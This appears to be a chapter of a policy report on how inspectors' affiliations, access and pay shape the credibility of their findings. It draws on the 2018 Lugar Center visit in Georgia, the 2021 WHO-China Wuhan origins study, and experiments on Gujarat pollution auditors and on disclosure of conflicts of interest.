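In a letter of July 2018, Georgia had already invited every party to the convention to visit. Seventeen accepted, and Russia was not among them. Georgia and Germany's *Building Confidence through Transparency* (2018) lists 19 experts and diplomats, who came from the United States, Britain, Germany, Italy, Austria, Hungary, Montenegro, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Myanmar, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Mali, Uganda, Cameroon, Chile and Colombia. Three observers came from the European Union, the convention's support office and King's College London.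 Governments nominated their own experts, and Germany offered to pay for travel and lodging.

Filippa Lentzos, the observer from King's College, wrote a separate account. *Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia* (Lentzos, 2018) reports that the visitors first met as a group the afternoon before the visit, when they also received the rules. They chose a leader from Malaysia's defence ministry and picked four people with experience of high-containment laboratories to enter the most secure rooms.

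The visit lasted two days. On the first day, escorts led everyone through the ordinary laboratories, including the American unit. On the second, the group of four spent three hours in the high-containment suite while the others saw the warehouses, incinerator and offices. Visitors could question staff, submit written questions and ask for documents. They took no samples and could not bring cameras, and any photographs the escorts took for them would stay with the hosts.

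The visitors spent nearly three hours drafting their report in private. They had no substantial disagreements, but they chose their words carefully because they knew how governments would use them. They reported that the equipment, staff and microbes matched Georgia's declarations, and that they had "observed nothing that was inconsistent with prophylactic, protective and other peaceful purposes."

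Georgia's head of disease control described the result more strongly than the visitors had. Agenda.ge's *International experts say US founded Lugar Lab in Tbilisi works transparently* (2018) quotes him as saying that, according to the report, the laboratory's work only aims to prevent illness. The visitors had reported only what they observed, and according to Lentzos, they were not meant to judge formally whether Georgia complied with the convention. Their report also doesn't mention the alleged deaths. To investigate those, they would have needed medical records and the names of the supposed victims.

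### Friendly visitors and an unpersuaded accuser

Georgia and Germany presented the visit in Geneva in December 2018, and Russia, China, the United States, Britain and Sweden commented. Lentzos summarises the comments without saying which country made each one. Some concerned the visitors' skills and whether they should take samples. Another was that such visits have no robust method and may therefore reach politically motivated conclusions. This was probably Russia's view, or close to it.

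After the visit, Russia continued to make accusations about American military involvement in foreign laboratories. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of violating the convention and used both of the convention's formal complaint procedures. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) reports that a meeting of the parties reached no consensus on whether the allegations had merit. Russia then proposed that the Security Council set up a commission to investigate.

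The objection about method has some merit. The hosts had almost four months to prepare, set the programme and escorted the visitors throughout. They could also comment on the report before it was final, although Georgia and Germany say that they did not help to write it. Some visitors had affiliations that gave them an interest in the outcome. NCDC (2018), a presentation by the Georgian disease control centre that runs the laboratory, lists the American defence department, the German foreign ministry and the European Union among the centre's donors, and the United States, Germany and the European Union all had people on the visit. Even Lentzos came at Georgia's invitation, and Georgia submitted her independent report to the convention's meeting.

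However, any party could apply, and Georgia did not handpick a team of allies. The rules required the report to include dissenting opinions. A visitor from Iraq or Myanmar had no obvious reason to protect an American military unit. Lentzos observed at least half a dozen requests for documents, and the staff answered them.

The more serious weakness was that the visit could detect little. Suppose a two-day escorted tour without samples would catch 20% of violators and wrongly accuse 5% of innocent laboratories. After a clearance, a government that had put the chance of a violation at 50% should lower it only to 46%, and one that had put it at 95% should lower it only to 94%. These figures already assume that every visitor is honest, so the visitors' nationality makes no difference to them.

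Russia might also have rejected a much better visit. In the trilateral visits, the accusers chose the inspectors themselves and still remained suspicious. The Soviet team that toured derelict American plants in 1991 claimed afterward that the plants were a reserve for future weapons. The American and British teams also remained suspicious, though with much better reason. An accuser can always argue, sometimes correctly, that the evidence is in the next building or that the hosts have removed it.

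An accuser could make its objections easier to assess by stating them before the visit. Under the trilateral rules, the visiting side had to give its hosts a written "expression of concern" listing the features it thought broke the convention. A similar document for the Lugar Center could have named the experiments and the alleged victims, and visitors could have used it to choose which records and samples to examine. Russia could also have sent an observer, as the accusing state may under the chemical convention. If Russia had refused to do either, other governments would have had better reason to discount its later complaints.

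Lentzos, by contrast, thinks formal interviews and written questions are unnecessary on a friendly visit and could be counterproductive, because they make the visit look like an inspection. She may be right about visits meant for sharing good practice. But Georgia's deputy foreign minister had called this visit a "tool to counter false media propaganda", and a visit with that purpose needs evidence that can persuade people who don't already trust the host.

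### The convention's talks at the end of 2026

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention and put verification back on their agenda after two decades. The group decides by consensus, so any government can block a decision.

By February 2026 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had agreed that a conference in 2027 should create another group, open to all of them, to discuss compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports a dispute over what the group should cover. The United States wanted to limit discussion of verification to the ban on developing, making, acquiring and keeping weapons and the duty to destroy them. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the promise to share biological technology for peaceful uses.

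The parties also disagree about whether the new group should consider legally binding measures. The United States questioned the wording on such measures in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A year earlier President Donald Trump had proposed verifying the convention with artificial intelligence, but The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* notes that the White House published no plan. Russia still wants the parties to consider its proposal on military laboratories abroad, which would presumably cover units like the American one in Tbilisi.

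The draft would create a panel of scientific advisers who serve as individuals and declare their conflicts of interest. In August delegates could not agree on what should happen if an adviser hid a conflict, or whether to hold her nominating government responsible. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports and has served on such committees, thinks experts take declarations seriously because a false one could damage their careers. That deterrent is probably weaker for an expert whose government wants her to stay silent about a conflict.

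At the end of August the parties had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft text. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, as warning that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The working group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. If the session succeeds, governments can start discussing verification in 2027, but they will still have no inspectors.

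## The WHO and China team in Wuhan and its members' affiliations

In January and February 2021, a team of 17 Chinese and 17 international members studied the origins of the COVID-19 virus in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors first noticed the disease. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, had set up the study with China. It was a scientific project, not an inspection, and the team had no mandate to audit laboratories or look for military work.

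Many people nevertheless treated part of its report as the result of an inspection. The team visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a civilian institute known for its research on bat coronaviruses, and rated a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" as the source of the pandemic. Readers took this as clearing the institute, which the United States had just accused of also working for the Chinese military. Even a sound finding about the pandemic would not have settled that accusation, because whether a laboratory had an accident does not show whether it does military work.

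### The allegation of military work

On 15 January 2021, the day after the international scientists arrived in Wuhan, the State Department published a fact sheet alleging that the institute had "collaborated on publications and secret projects with China's military" and had done classified research for it, including animal experiments, since at least 2017. The department also argued that foreign donors had a right to know whether secret military projects had used their money. It named no projects and published no supporting documents. Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, later called the finding a high-confidence assessment but would not elaborate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Wuhan lab’s ‘Bat Lady’ denies US intel on collaboration with Chinese military*.

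China's foreign ministry responded on 18 January that the United States should open up one of its own biological laboratories, according to DFRLab's *China revives conspiracy theory blaming U.S. for COVID-19* (2021). Shi Zhengli, who leads the institute's coronavirus research, denied the allegation in an online lecture in March. She said that all the institute's research was open and that she knew of no work with the army. Jamie Metzl, a member of a WHO advisory committee who had asked her about it, said that her claim and the American one could not both be true. Both could be true if the institute had hidden such work from her, although she described herself as responsible for its research.

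Later evidence supports a weaker version of the American claim. NBC News linked Shi to at least two military scientists who had worked with her on coronaviruses, according to *Wuhan virologist who worked on bat coronaviruses tied to military scientists* (DeMarche, 2021). In a declassified report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2023), American intelligence agencies described the institute as independent of the military but said that its staff had worked with military scientists on public health and biosafety. They said military researchers had used its laboratories for work on viruses and vaccines. Between 2017 and 2019, they added, the institute had also funded research on pathogens and early disease warning for the military's "defensive and biosecurity needs".

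The Biological Weapons Convention permits defensive research, so the work ODNI describes would not be military misuse under that treaty. It could still be misuse if it broke a donor's conditions, but ODNI does not trace any foreign money. American agencies had some reason to back their government's earlier accusation, which makes their milder account more believable than that accusation. The agencies kept some of the supporting information in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot check it.

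### Who chose the team and who held the data

The scientists in Wuhan could not have tested any of this under their mandate. In May 2020 WHO's member states had asked its director-general to identify the "zoonotic source" of the virus, meaning the animal it came from. China and WHO then agreed terms of reference, available in a final draft dated 31 July, WHO (2020). The two sides promised not to exclude any hypothesis, but the studies they listed concern hospital records, death registers, stored blood, market goods and animals. The draft mentions laboratory workers only as one of several groups whose stored blood might be worth testing. It does not mention military work, and it lists fields of expertise such as epidemiology and food safety, but not the investigation of laboratory accidents.

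The draft required China and WHO to agree on the final membership of the international team. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *WHO calls for further studies, data on origin of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, which reprints a WHO release, the two sides also agreed that WHO would select the international scientists. The joint report, WHO (2021), states that WHO issued a call for experts in August 2020 and considered the applicants alongside people whom governments had proposed. WHO sent China a list of ten names on 30 September, and China replied on 15 October that it had no objection. This account gives no sign that China struck anyone off. But WHO drew up the list knowing that China would have to accept it, so the veto may still have shaped the choice.

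Seven more people from WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health joined the ten experts. Peter Ben Embarek, a WHO food safety scientist, and Liang Wannian of Tsinghua University in Beijing led the team. All members officially served as individuals and had an equal say in the conclusions.

At least eight of the 17 Chinese members worked for national, provincial or city centres for disease control, according to the membership list in the report's annexes (WHO, 2021). These centres had handled the early outbreak. One member came from the Wuhan centre, which had moved its laboratory close to the Huanan market, the site of many early cases, on 2 December 2019. The team counted that move among the arguments for an accident. At least two other members worked at institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which also runs the Wuhan Institute of Virology. These members had closer ties to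 the laboratories in question than most of their foreign colleagues, but the report describes declarations of interest only for the international members.

Chinese researchers also held the data and did most of the analysis. They began the agreed studies before the visit and discussed them with the WHO team in four online meetings, according to China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021). The international scientists then reviewed the results during 28 days in Wuhan, the first 14 in quarantine. They could question the method used to search for early COVID-19 cases but could not repeat the search, in which staff at 233 health institutions had checked 76,253 patient records from October and November 2019. The staff found 92 possible cases, and later testing and review ruled out all of them.

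The team's access to data varied by subject. Marion Koopmans, a Dutch virologist who helped lead the work on virus genetics, said that her group had reanalysed the original sequence data. Chinese scientists also ran extra analyses at the visitors' request. But in WHO's *Press briefing by the international team studying the origins of the COVID-19* (2021), Ben Embarek acknowledged difficulties in getting raw data in some areas. He attributed them to privacy law and to the work of extracting so many records in a short time. *WHO says its own report on COVID origin is inadequate* (McGregor, 2021) reports that the visiting scientists had told WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, about the same difficulties, and that he made them public.

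### Peter Daszak

Peter Daszak's affiliation drew the most criticism. He led the international side of the group on animals and the environment, and was president of EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit organisation that studies viruses that could cause pandemics. EcoHealth had passed about $600,000 of American government research money to the Wuhan institute. During the team's visit, the institute named EcoHealth as a collaborator. Daszak had a strong interest in the result, because his organisation might have shared the blame if the institute's work had caused the pandemic.

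The case for including him is that he knew the institute's work. Few people outside China had planned research with the institute, and someone who had could judge whether its scientists were fully describing their samples and experiments. He also knew animal viruses, which suited the team's main task of looking for an animal source. In the first section's example, an expert who hid half of her findings still gave more informative reports than an independent novice.

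That comparison only favours Daszak if his knowledge of the institute made the team more likely to find a problem there, and his public statements give reason to doubt that it did. In February 2020, before anyone had investigated, he led a statement in the medical journal The Lancet. It dismissed the idea of a laboratory leak as a "conspiracy theory", according to Thacker's BMJ news report *Covid-19*. In March 2021 Daszak called the institute's decision to take down a public database of thousands of virus samples "absolutely reasonable". Having worked with the institute, he could have pressed it on what the database contained.

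His disclosures were also poor. The Lancet statement declared no competing interests, and Daszak later told the Washington Post that he had none. In November 2020 the campaign group US Right to Know published emails showing that he had organised the statement without disclosing that he funded Shi's work through American grants. The Lancet did not publish an addendum about EcoHealth's funding of researchers in China until June 2021, four months after the team left Wuhan.

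WHO required the international members to declare their interests, shared the declarations within the team and concluded that none of the declared interests interfered with the study's independence. The joint report omits what the members declared and why WHO considered it harmless, so readers could not use the declarations to decide how far to discount a member's judgement. Experiments suggest that people often make such adjustments badly even when interests are disclosed.

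The WHO could have used Daszak's knowledge without giving him a say in the conclusions. As a witness, he could have handed over grant applications and progress reports, explained the projects and suggested questions for the institute. The accusing state's observer has a similar role in a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

His documents were valuable because grant applications record what scientists planned to do, and because China could not withhold the copies in the United States. The Intercept, a news organisation, obtained several of his grants and applications by suing the National Institutes of Health. In 2018 he asked the American Defense Department to fund the creation of chimeric SARS viruses, which combine parts of different viruses, but the department declined. DRASTIC, a group of online investigators, later published the leaked application.

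### How the team reached "extremely unlikely"

The team visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology on 3 February 2021. The head of its highest-security laboratory showed the visitors around, and Shi described her work on bat coronaviruses. Staff told them that everyone had tested negative for antibodies to the virus, that nobody had had an unusual respiratory illness in the previous year, and that routine outside audits had found no problems.

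WHO's notes of the visit also record that the institute's director said it could help to defuse conspiracy theories, and that a presentation on the institute's work ended with a request that the team endorse its application to become a WHO collaborating centre. The institute was therefore hoping for something close to a clearance from a team that had not come to inspect it.

The team considered four ways the virus might have reached people and rated each on a five-step scale from "extremely unlikely" to "very likely". The report calls this scale arbitrary.

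| Route | Rating |
|---|---|
| From an animal through a second animal species | Likely to very likely |
| Directly from an animal | Possible to likely |
| Through frozen or other food | Possible |
| Through a laboratory accident | Extremely unlikely |

The team's main arguments against a laboratory accident were that no laboratory had a record of a closely related virus before December 2019, that staff had tested negative, and that the relevant laboratories in Wuhan were well managed. Most of this information came from the laboratories themselves. Ben Embarek told journalists that the team had relied on what laboratory staff and managers said and had not done a full audit. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, was satisfied with the institute's answers about staff health and safety, but said that a forensic examination would have been much more complex and was not the team's purpose.

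The rating therefore claimed more than the visit could support. A team that hears no evidence of an accident from the people who might have caused one has learned little about whether it happened. The team could not judge how likely an accident was, but the scale had no option for that. The rating also influenced the team's recommendations. The team proposed further research on the other three routes, but for a laboratory accident it suggested only routine safety reviews worldwide and attention to any new evidence.

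Members discussed the ratings until they all agreed. Ben Embarek thought this made the report stronger than one with two or three competing views, and said that members would have published their differences if they had failed to agree. When a journalist asked whether members' individual estimates were available, he described the consensus and didn't mention any. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the international scientists would have chosen the same words if they hadn't needed the agreement of their Chinese colleagues, who made up half of the team. Ben Embarek acknowledged political pressure "from all sides", including from outside China, but said that nobody had pressed the team to remove a critical element.

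### The director-general's dissent and the open letters

On 30 March 2021, the day WHO published the report, its head, Tedros, told member states that he did not believe the assessment of a laboratory accident was "extensive enough". He offered to send further missions with specialist experts. According to Health Policy Watch, he criticised this assessment, one of the report's main conclusions, in a closed briefing before the report came out. He welcomed the rest as "a very important beginning" (UN News, 2021). Zarocostas reported in The Lancet that Tedros said all hypotheses remained on the table.

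Tedros's criticism carries some weight because WHO had a reason to avoid offending China, whose cooperation it needed for any further study. However, WHO also depended on governments that wanted it to take a tougher line with China.

Despite the dissent, others used the visit as a defence. Liang presented the study to more than 40 European diplomats, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In August 2021 Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked him about a report by US Republicans that blamed the Wuhan institute for the pandemic. He replied that the joint team had visited the institute and held thorough exchanges with its experts.

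Outside scientists had already published two open letters criticising the study. A third, *Open Letter to the World Health Organization* (Courtier, Demaneuf, Metzl and colleagues, 2021), set out on 30 April 2021 how WHO should run the next phase. Its 26 signatories included Filippa Lentzos, who had observed the visit to the Lugar Center in Georgia. The signatories were not neutral either, since Demaneuf belonged to DRASTIC and several others were prominent critics of the first study.

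They asked WHO to remove the host's veto over the team's membership and exclude experts with conflicts of interest. They also wanted it to add specialists in biosafety, data analysis and forensic investigation, as they say it did after SARS escaped from laboratories in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003 and 2004. Their much longer list of access requests included raw patient data, laboratory notebooks, the missing virus databases, and confidential interviews, using WHO-appointed interpreters if necessary. They rejected privacy law as a reason to withhold patient data, pointing to a Chinese study that had used de-identified records of 35,040 Wuhan residents.

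One of their questions shows how inspectors with better access could have tested the institute's account. Its scientists said that all staff had tested negative for antibodies in March 2020, when about 4.4% of Wuhan's urban population would have tested positive. If the institute's 590 staff and students had faced the same risk, the chance of no positive result would be 0.956^590, far below one in a billion. For a group of 85, it would be 0.956^85, or about 2%. The calculation is only suggestive, because laboratory staff may have been more careful than other residents or away from the city. A positive test would also have been weak evidence about the pandemic's origin, since staff could have caught the virus elsewhere in Wuhan. But an inspector with a staff list and stored blood samples could have checked the institute's claim.

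That evidence probably existed. American intelligence agencies believe that the institute keeps blood samples and health records for all its laboratory staff. According to ODNI, China's National Security Commission investigated the institute in early 2020 and took blood from its researchers. The joint team was told only that the results were negative.

### Affiliation and access

The honest and friendly inspectors of the first section's worked example help to separate the harm from members' ties from the harm from poor access. Both detected 70% of violations, but the friendly one buried half of her findings. Suppose that talks with staff and a guided tour, without records or samples, would detect only 10%. The chance that a cleared site is in violation is then:

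| Inspector | Full audit, detecting 70% | Talks and a tour, detecting 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7.3% | 19.1% |
| Friendly | 14.3% | 19.6% |

Replacing the friendly inspector with an honest one halves the risk that remains after a clearance if the inspection is a full audit, but lowers it by only half a percentage point if the inspection consists of talks and a tour. Giving the friendly inspector the access needed for an audit would lower the risk far more than replacing her. On these figures, the joint team's finding about laboratories would have been weak evidence even if no member had had ties to the laboratories.

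Affiliation can also do harm in two ways that the example leaves out. An inspector with a stake in the findings may ask for less access, and Daszak's defence of the missing database suggests how this could happen. Such an inspector's presence can also discredit work that the conflict of interest did not affect. For instance, the joint team traced farmed wild animals from stalls in the Huanan market to the farms that supplied them, and people who distrusted Daszak had a reason to doubt that work too.

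The Lancet's own task force on the origins of the virus sent no mission to Wuhan, yet it suffered this second kind of harm, losing credibility because of who was on it. Daszak, its best-known member, resigned in June 2021, but his departure did not solve the problem, because other members also had links to EcoHealth. That September its chairman, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, shut it down because of those links. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who had signed the April letter, said that too many members had "disqualifying conflicts of interest".

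WHO tried to solve the membership problem with a new body, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). Under WHO's *Terms of Reference for the Scientific Advisory Group* (2021), it recruits up to 25 members through an open call, and no government can veto them. Members must be free of "any real, potential or apparent conflicts of interest" and must report new ones. They are unpaid apart from travel costs and may not take instructions from governments. The list of relevant expertise now includes biosafety and laboratory security. SAGO normally decides by consensus, but if members cannot agree, its reports must include minority opinions.

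These rules made SAGO more independent of China than of WHO. WHO appoints the members, can dismiss them at any time if its interests require it, and decides whether to publish their reports. Several members of the first team also joined SAGO, including Koopmans, the Danish epidemiologist Thea Fischer and the Chinese geneticist Yang Yungui. They were among the few people who had seen the data in Wuhan. But SAGO's tasks included evaluating the study they had helped write, and a rule against financial ties does not address scientists' interest in defending their own conclusions.

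SAGO's June 2025 report found that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but the group could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident. WHO had asked China for genetic sequences from early patients and for information about laboratory work and safety, but China had supplied neither. WHO could choose and vet SAGO's members but had no power to make China hand over the records.

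## Experiments on auditors' pay and disclosed interests

SAGO's members work under stricter rules than the first Wuhan team, but nobody knows what a team chosen under those rules would have reported in 2021. Experiments can answer this kind of question by putting similar inspectors, or even the same ones, under different rules and comparing their reports. The most informative experiment changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors of polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Other experiments, mostly with students, tested the disclosure of interests, which Peter Daszak's critics said was missing from the Lancet statement.

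### How factories bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

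Audit teams needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified them every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers. Because plants could shop around, a reputation for leniency brought auditors business. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and hardly used them.

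To find out how false the reports were, the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat the measurements, unannounced, at plants under this system. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but in the repeat measurements 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of plants as just inside the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range.

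### Random assignment, pooled pay and repeat measurements

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. At the reformed plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. The engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within about ten days. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

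Under the old system, the share of readings within the limit was 28.8 percentage points higher in auditors' reports than in the repeat measurements. The reform cut this gap by 23.4 points, or about 80%.

These figures also show how reliable a clearance was. At the old-system plants, about 44% of readings actually exceeded the limit. Even if auditors never raised a false alarm, about 34% of the readings they cleared were too high, so a clearance was weak evidence of compliance. At the reformed plants, about 38% of readings exceeded the limit, but only about 8% of the cleared ones did. Any false alarms would raise both the 34% and the 8% somewhat.

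Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so the reform did not simply attract more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. Auditors at reformed plants still placed 39% of soot and dust readings just inside the limit, while only 14% of the repeat measurements fell there.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants, though capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

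The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit. Honest reports led plants to clean up where a severe penalty was likely.

### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers introduced the reform as a package because they had too few plants to test each part alone. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, pooled pay, higher fees, repeat measurements or bonuses.

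Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Auditors could pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant if nobody repeated their measurements. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business even if someone occasionally checked their readings. Random assignment would also fail if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

There is weaker evidence about the individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others at the start of 2010, when the accuracy bonuses began. Under the old system, auditors also reported more accurately if the colleges had recently rechecked one of their clients. Both findings suggest that checking auditors' work makes their reports more accurate, whoever pays them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent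 Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses pooled funding for AI evaluators, but an institution that adopts only pooled funding should not expect an 80% improvement.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors. About three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year under either system. Some were exempt or had closed, but others risked a penalty, and under the old system especially dirty plants seem to have avoided filing.

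### Disclosure and the jars of coins

The Gujarat reform took away the plants' control over their auditors. Powerful clients and auditors tend to resist such changes, and institutions often settle for disclosure. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) gives an American example. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stock markets, proposed to bar auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited. After the accounting firms lobbied heavily, the commission let them keep selling consulting but made companies disclose the fees.

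Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Jamal, Marshall and Tan (2016) note in *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?* that rules on auditor independence assume disclosure reduces bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can increase bias.

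Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. Of 147 students, 80 estimated the value of coins in six jars and earned more for accurate estimates. They saw each jar for only about ten seconds, from about three feet away. The other 67 were advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, which an estimator read before making an estimate.

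One group of advisers earned more when the estimators were accurate, and the estimators knew this. The other two groups earned more when the estimators guessed too high. In one of these groups, a note in large type under the advice disclosed the adviser's interest. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
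|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who saw the disclosure set their estimates about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice was $4 higher. Their average estimate was close to the true value only because students tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice offset this. Their individual estimates were more scattered and less accurate than those of estimators who did not know about the conflict. They also earned less, though the difference was just short of statistical significance.

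Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice and wanted to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, an effect the researchers call moral licensing.

The estimators discounted too little partly because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In a separate study, Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students also read a warning that the answer came from someone trying to push them in a particular direction, but the warnings made no significant difference.

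The students may have known too little about coin jars to correct for bad advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran a similar experiment with 261 people and four local houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Estimators received detailed information about each house and kept the same adviser throughout. They learned the true prices of two houses during the experiment, so they could notice if their adviser exaggerated. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose it suggested $255,000.

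Other experiments have found that disclosure does less harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce its perverse effects, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars to study advisers who care about their reputation. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. The second conclusion is of little help for inspections, because governments that doubt the IAEA cannot switch to another agency.

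Evidence from medicine is also mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research on laws that make drug companies disclose their payments to doctors. After Massachusetts passed one, doctors prescribed fewer branded drugs of several types, but also fewer generic ones. A later federal law hardly changed the average payment, and companies paid more money to fewer doctors.

These results are evidence against publishing an inspector's interest and leaving readers to correct for it, but not against collecting declarations of interest. Each student had only one adviser and could only discount the advice, whereas an inspection body that learns of a conflict can choose another inspector or use the person as a witness instead.

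### Bias in honest auditors

Auditors in Gujarat who invented readings must have known what they were doing. Moore and colleagues argue that such deliberate corruption is the exception among professionals. More often, they think, pressures build up gradually and slant the conclusions of people who believe they are being objective, a process they call moral seduction.

They illustrate it with an auditor who, in the first year, lets a client keep an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second year the client goes slightly too far, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on her earlier decision. In the third year she approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year she and the client are hiding what they did. At each step, she would immediately lose income and goodwill by objecting, while any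 penalty for staying silent is distant and uncertain.

The theory implies that threats of punishment have a limited effect, because people who don't think they are biased see no reason to change. It also implies that investigators will rarely find an incriminating email. An inspector who has worked with the same laboratory for years might gradually become biased in the same way.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether professionals favour whoever hires them. They gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult cases. They asked half to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. The cases were hypothetical and the difference was modest, but the auditors had reason to be careful. They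 had recently left Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after auditing the fraudulent energy company Enron, and the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias.

A second experiment, with 112 members of the public, casts more doubt on the idea that neutral pay makes inspectors neutral. Some participants advised the buyer of a fictional company and others advised the seller. Afterwards they privately estimated what the company was worth, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Advisers on a fixed fee were biased too, and the form of payment made no significant difference. The advisers' own estimates of how far their roles had swayed them accounted for only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

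In a third experiment, every adviser received a fixed fee and some never met their clients, but the bias remained. An inspector on a United Nations contract may therefore still favour a government if she thinks of herself as representing it. The Gujarat auditors responded strongly to new incentives, but they were reading instruments, which leaves less room for unconscious bias than valuing a company does.

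Studies of real audits are consistent with these findings, though less conclusive. Moore and colleagues cite several which found that auditors became less independent and made worse decisions the longer they worked for a client. Companies are also more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Researchers disagree about whether large consulting fees bias audits.

Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one funded by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. Such studies cannot fully separate the effect of a relationship from the reasons it exists. For example, a company with clean accounts may keep its auditor longer, in which case a long relationship would coincide with few violations even if the auditor were honest.

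Qualifications and experience do not seem to solve the problem. Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees, and neither age nor years of auditing affected the results in the experiment with professional auditors. In a test reported in *Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing*, eighty experienced auditors from international firms were reluctant to warn investors about a struggling client because they feared the warning would push it into bankruptcy.

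Moore and colleagues suggest rotating audit firms, so that a new auditor has no past decisions to defend. But rotation loses knowledge, as UNSCOM found when it could not get the same inspectors back. They also suggest making auditors answer to people whose expertise they respect but whose opinions they cannot guess. Arthur Andersen had an internal group meant to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled its advice on Enron.

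### From smoke to the purpose of research

The Gujarat reform worked partly because a second team could cheaply remeasure emissions from the same chimney. Inspectors can similarly recheck a uranium sample or a stock of growth medium, but they cannot measure what a laboratory intends to do with it. If two teams disagree about purpose, one may be lying, or both may have judged honestly.

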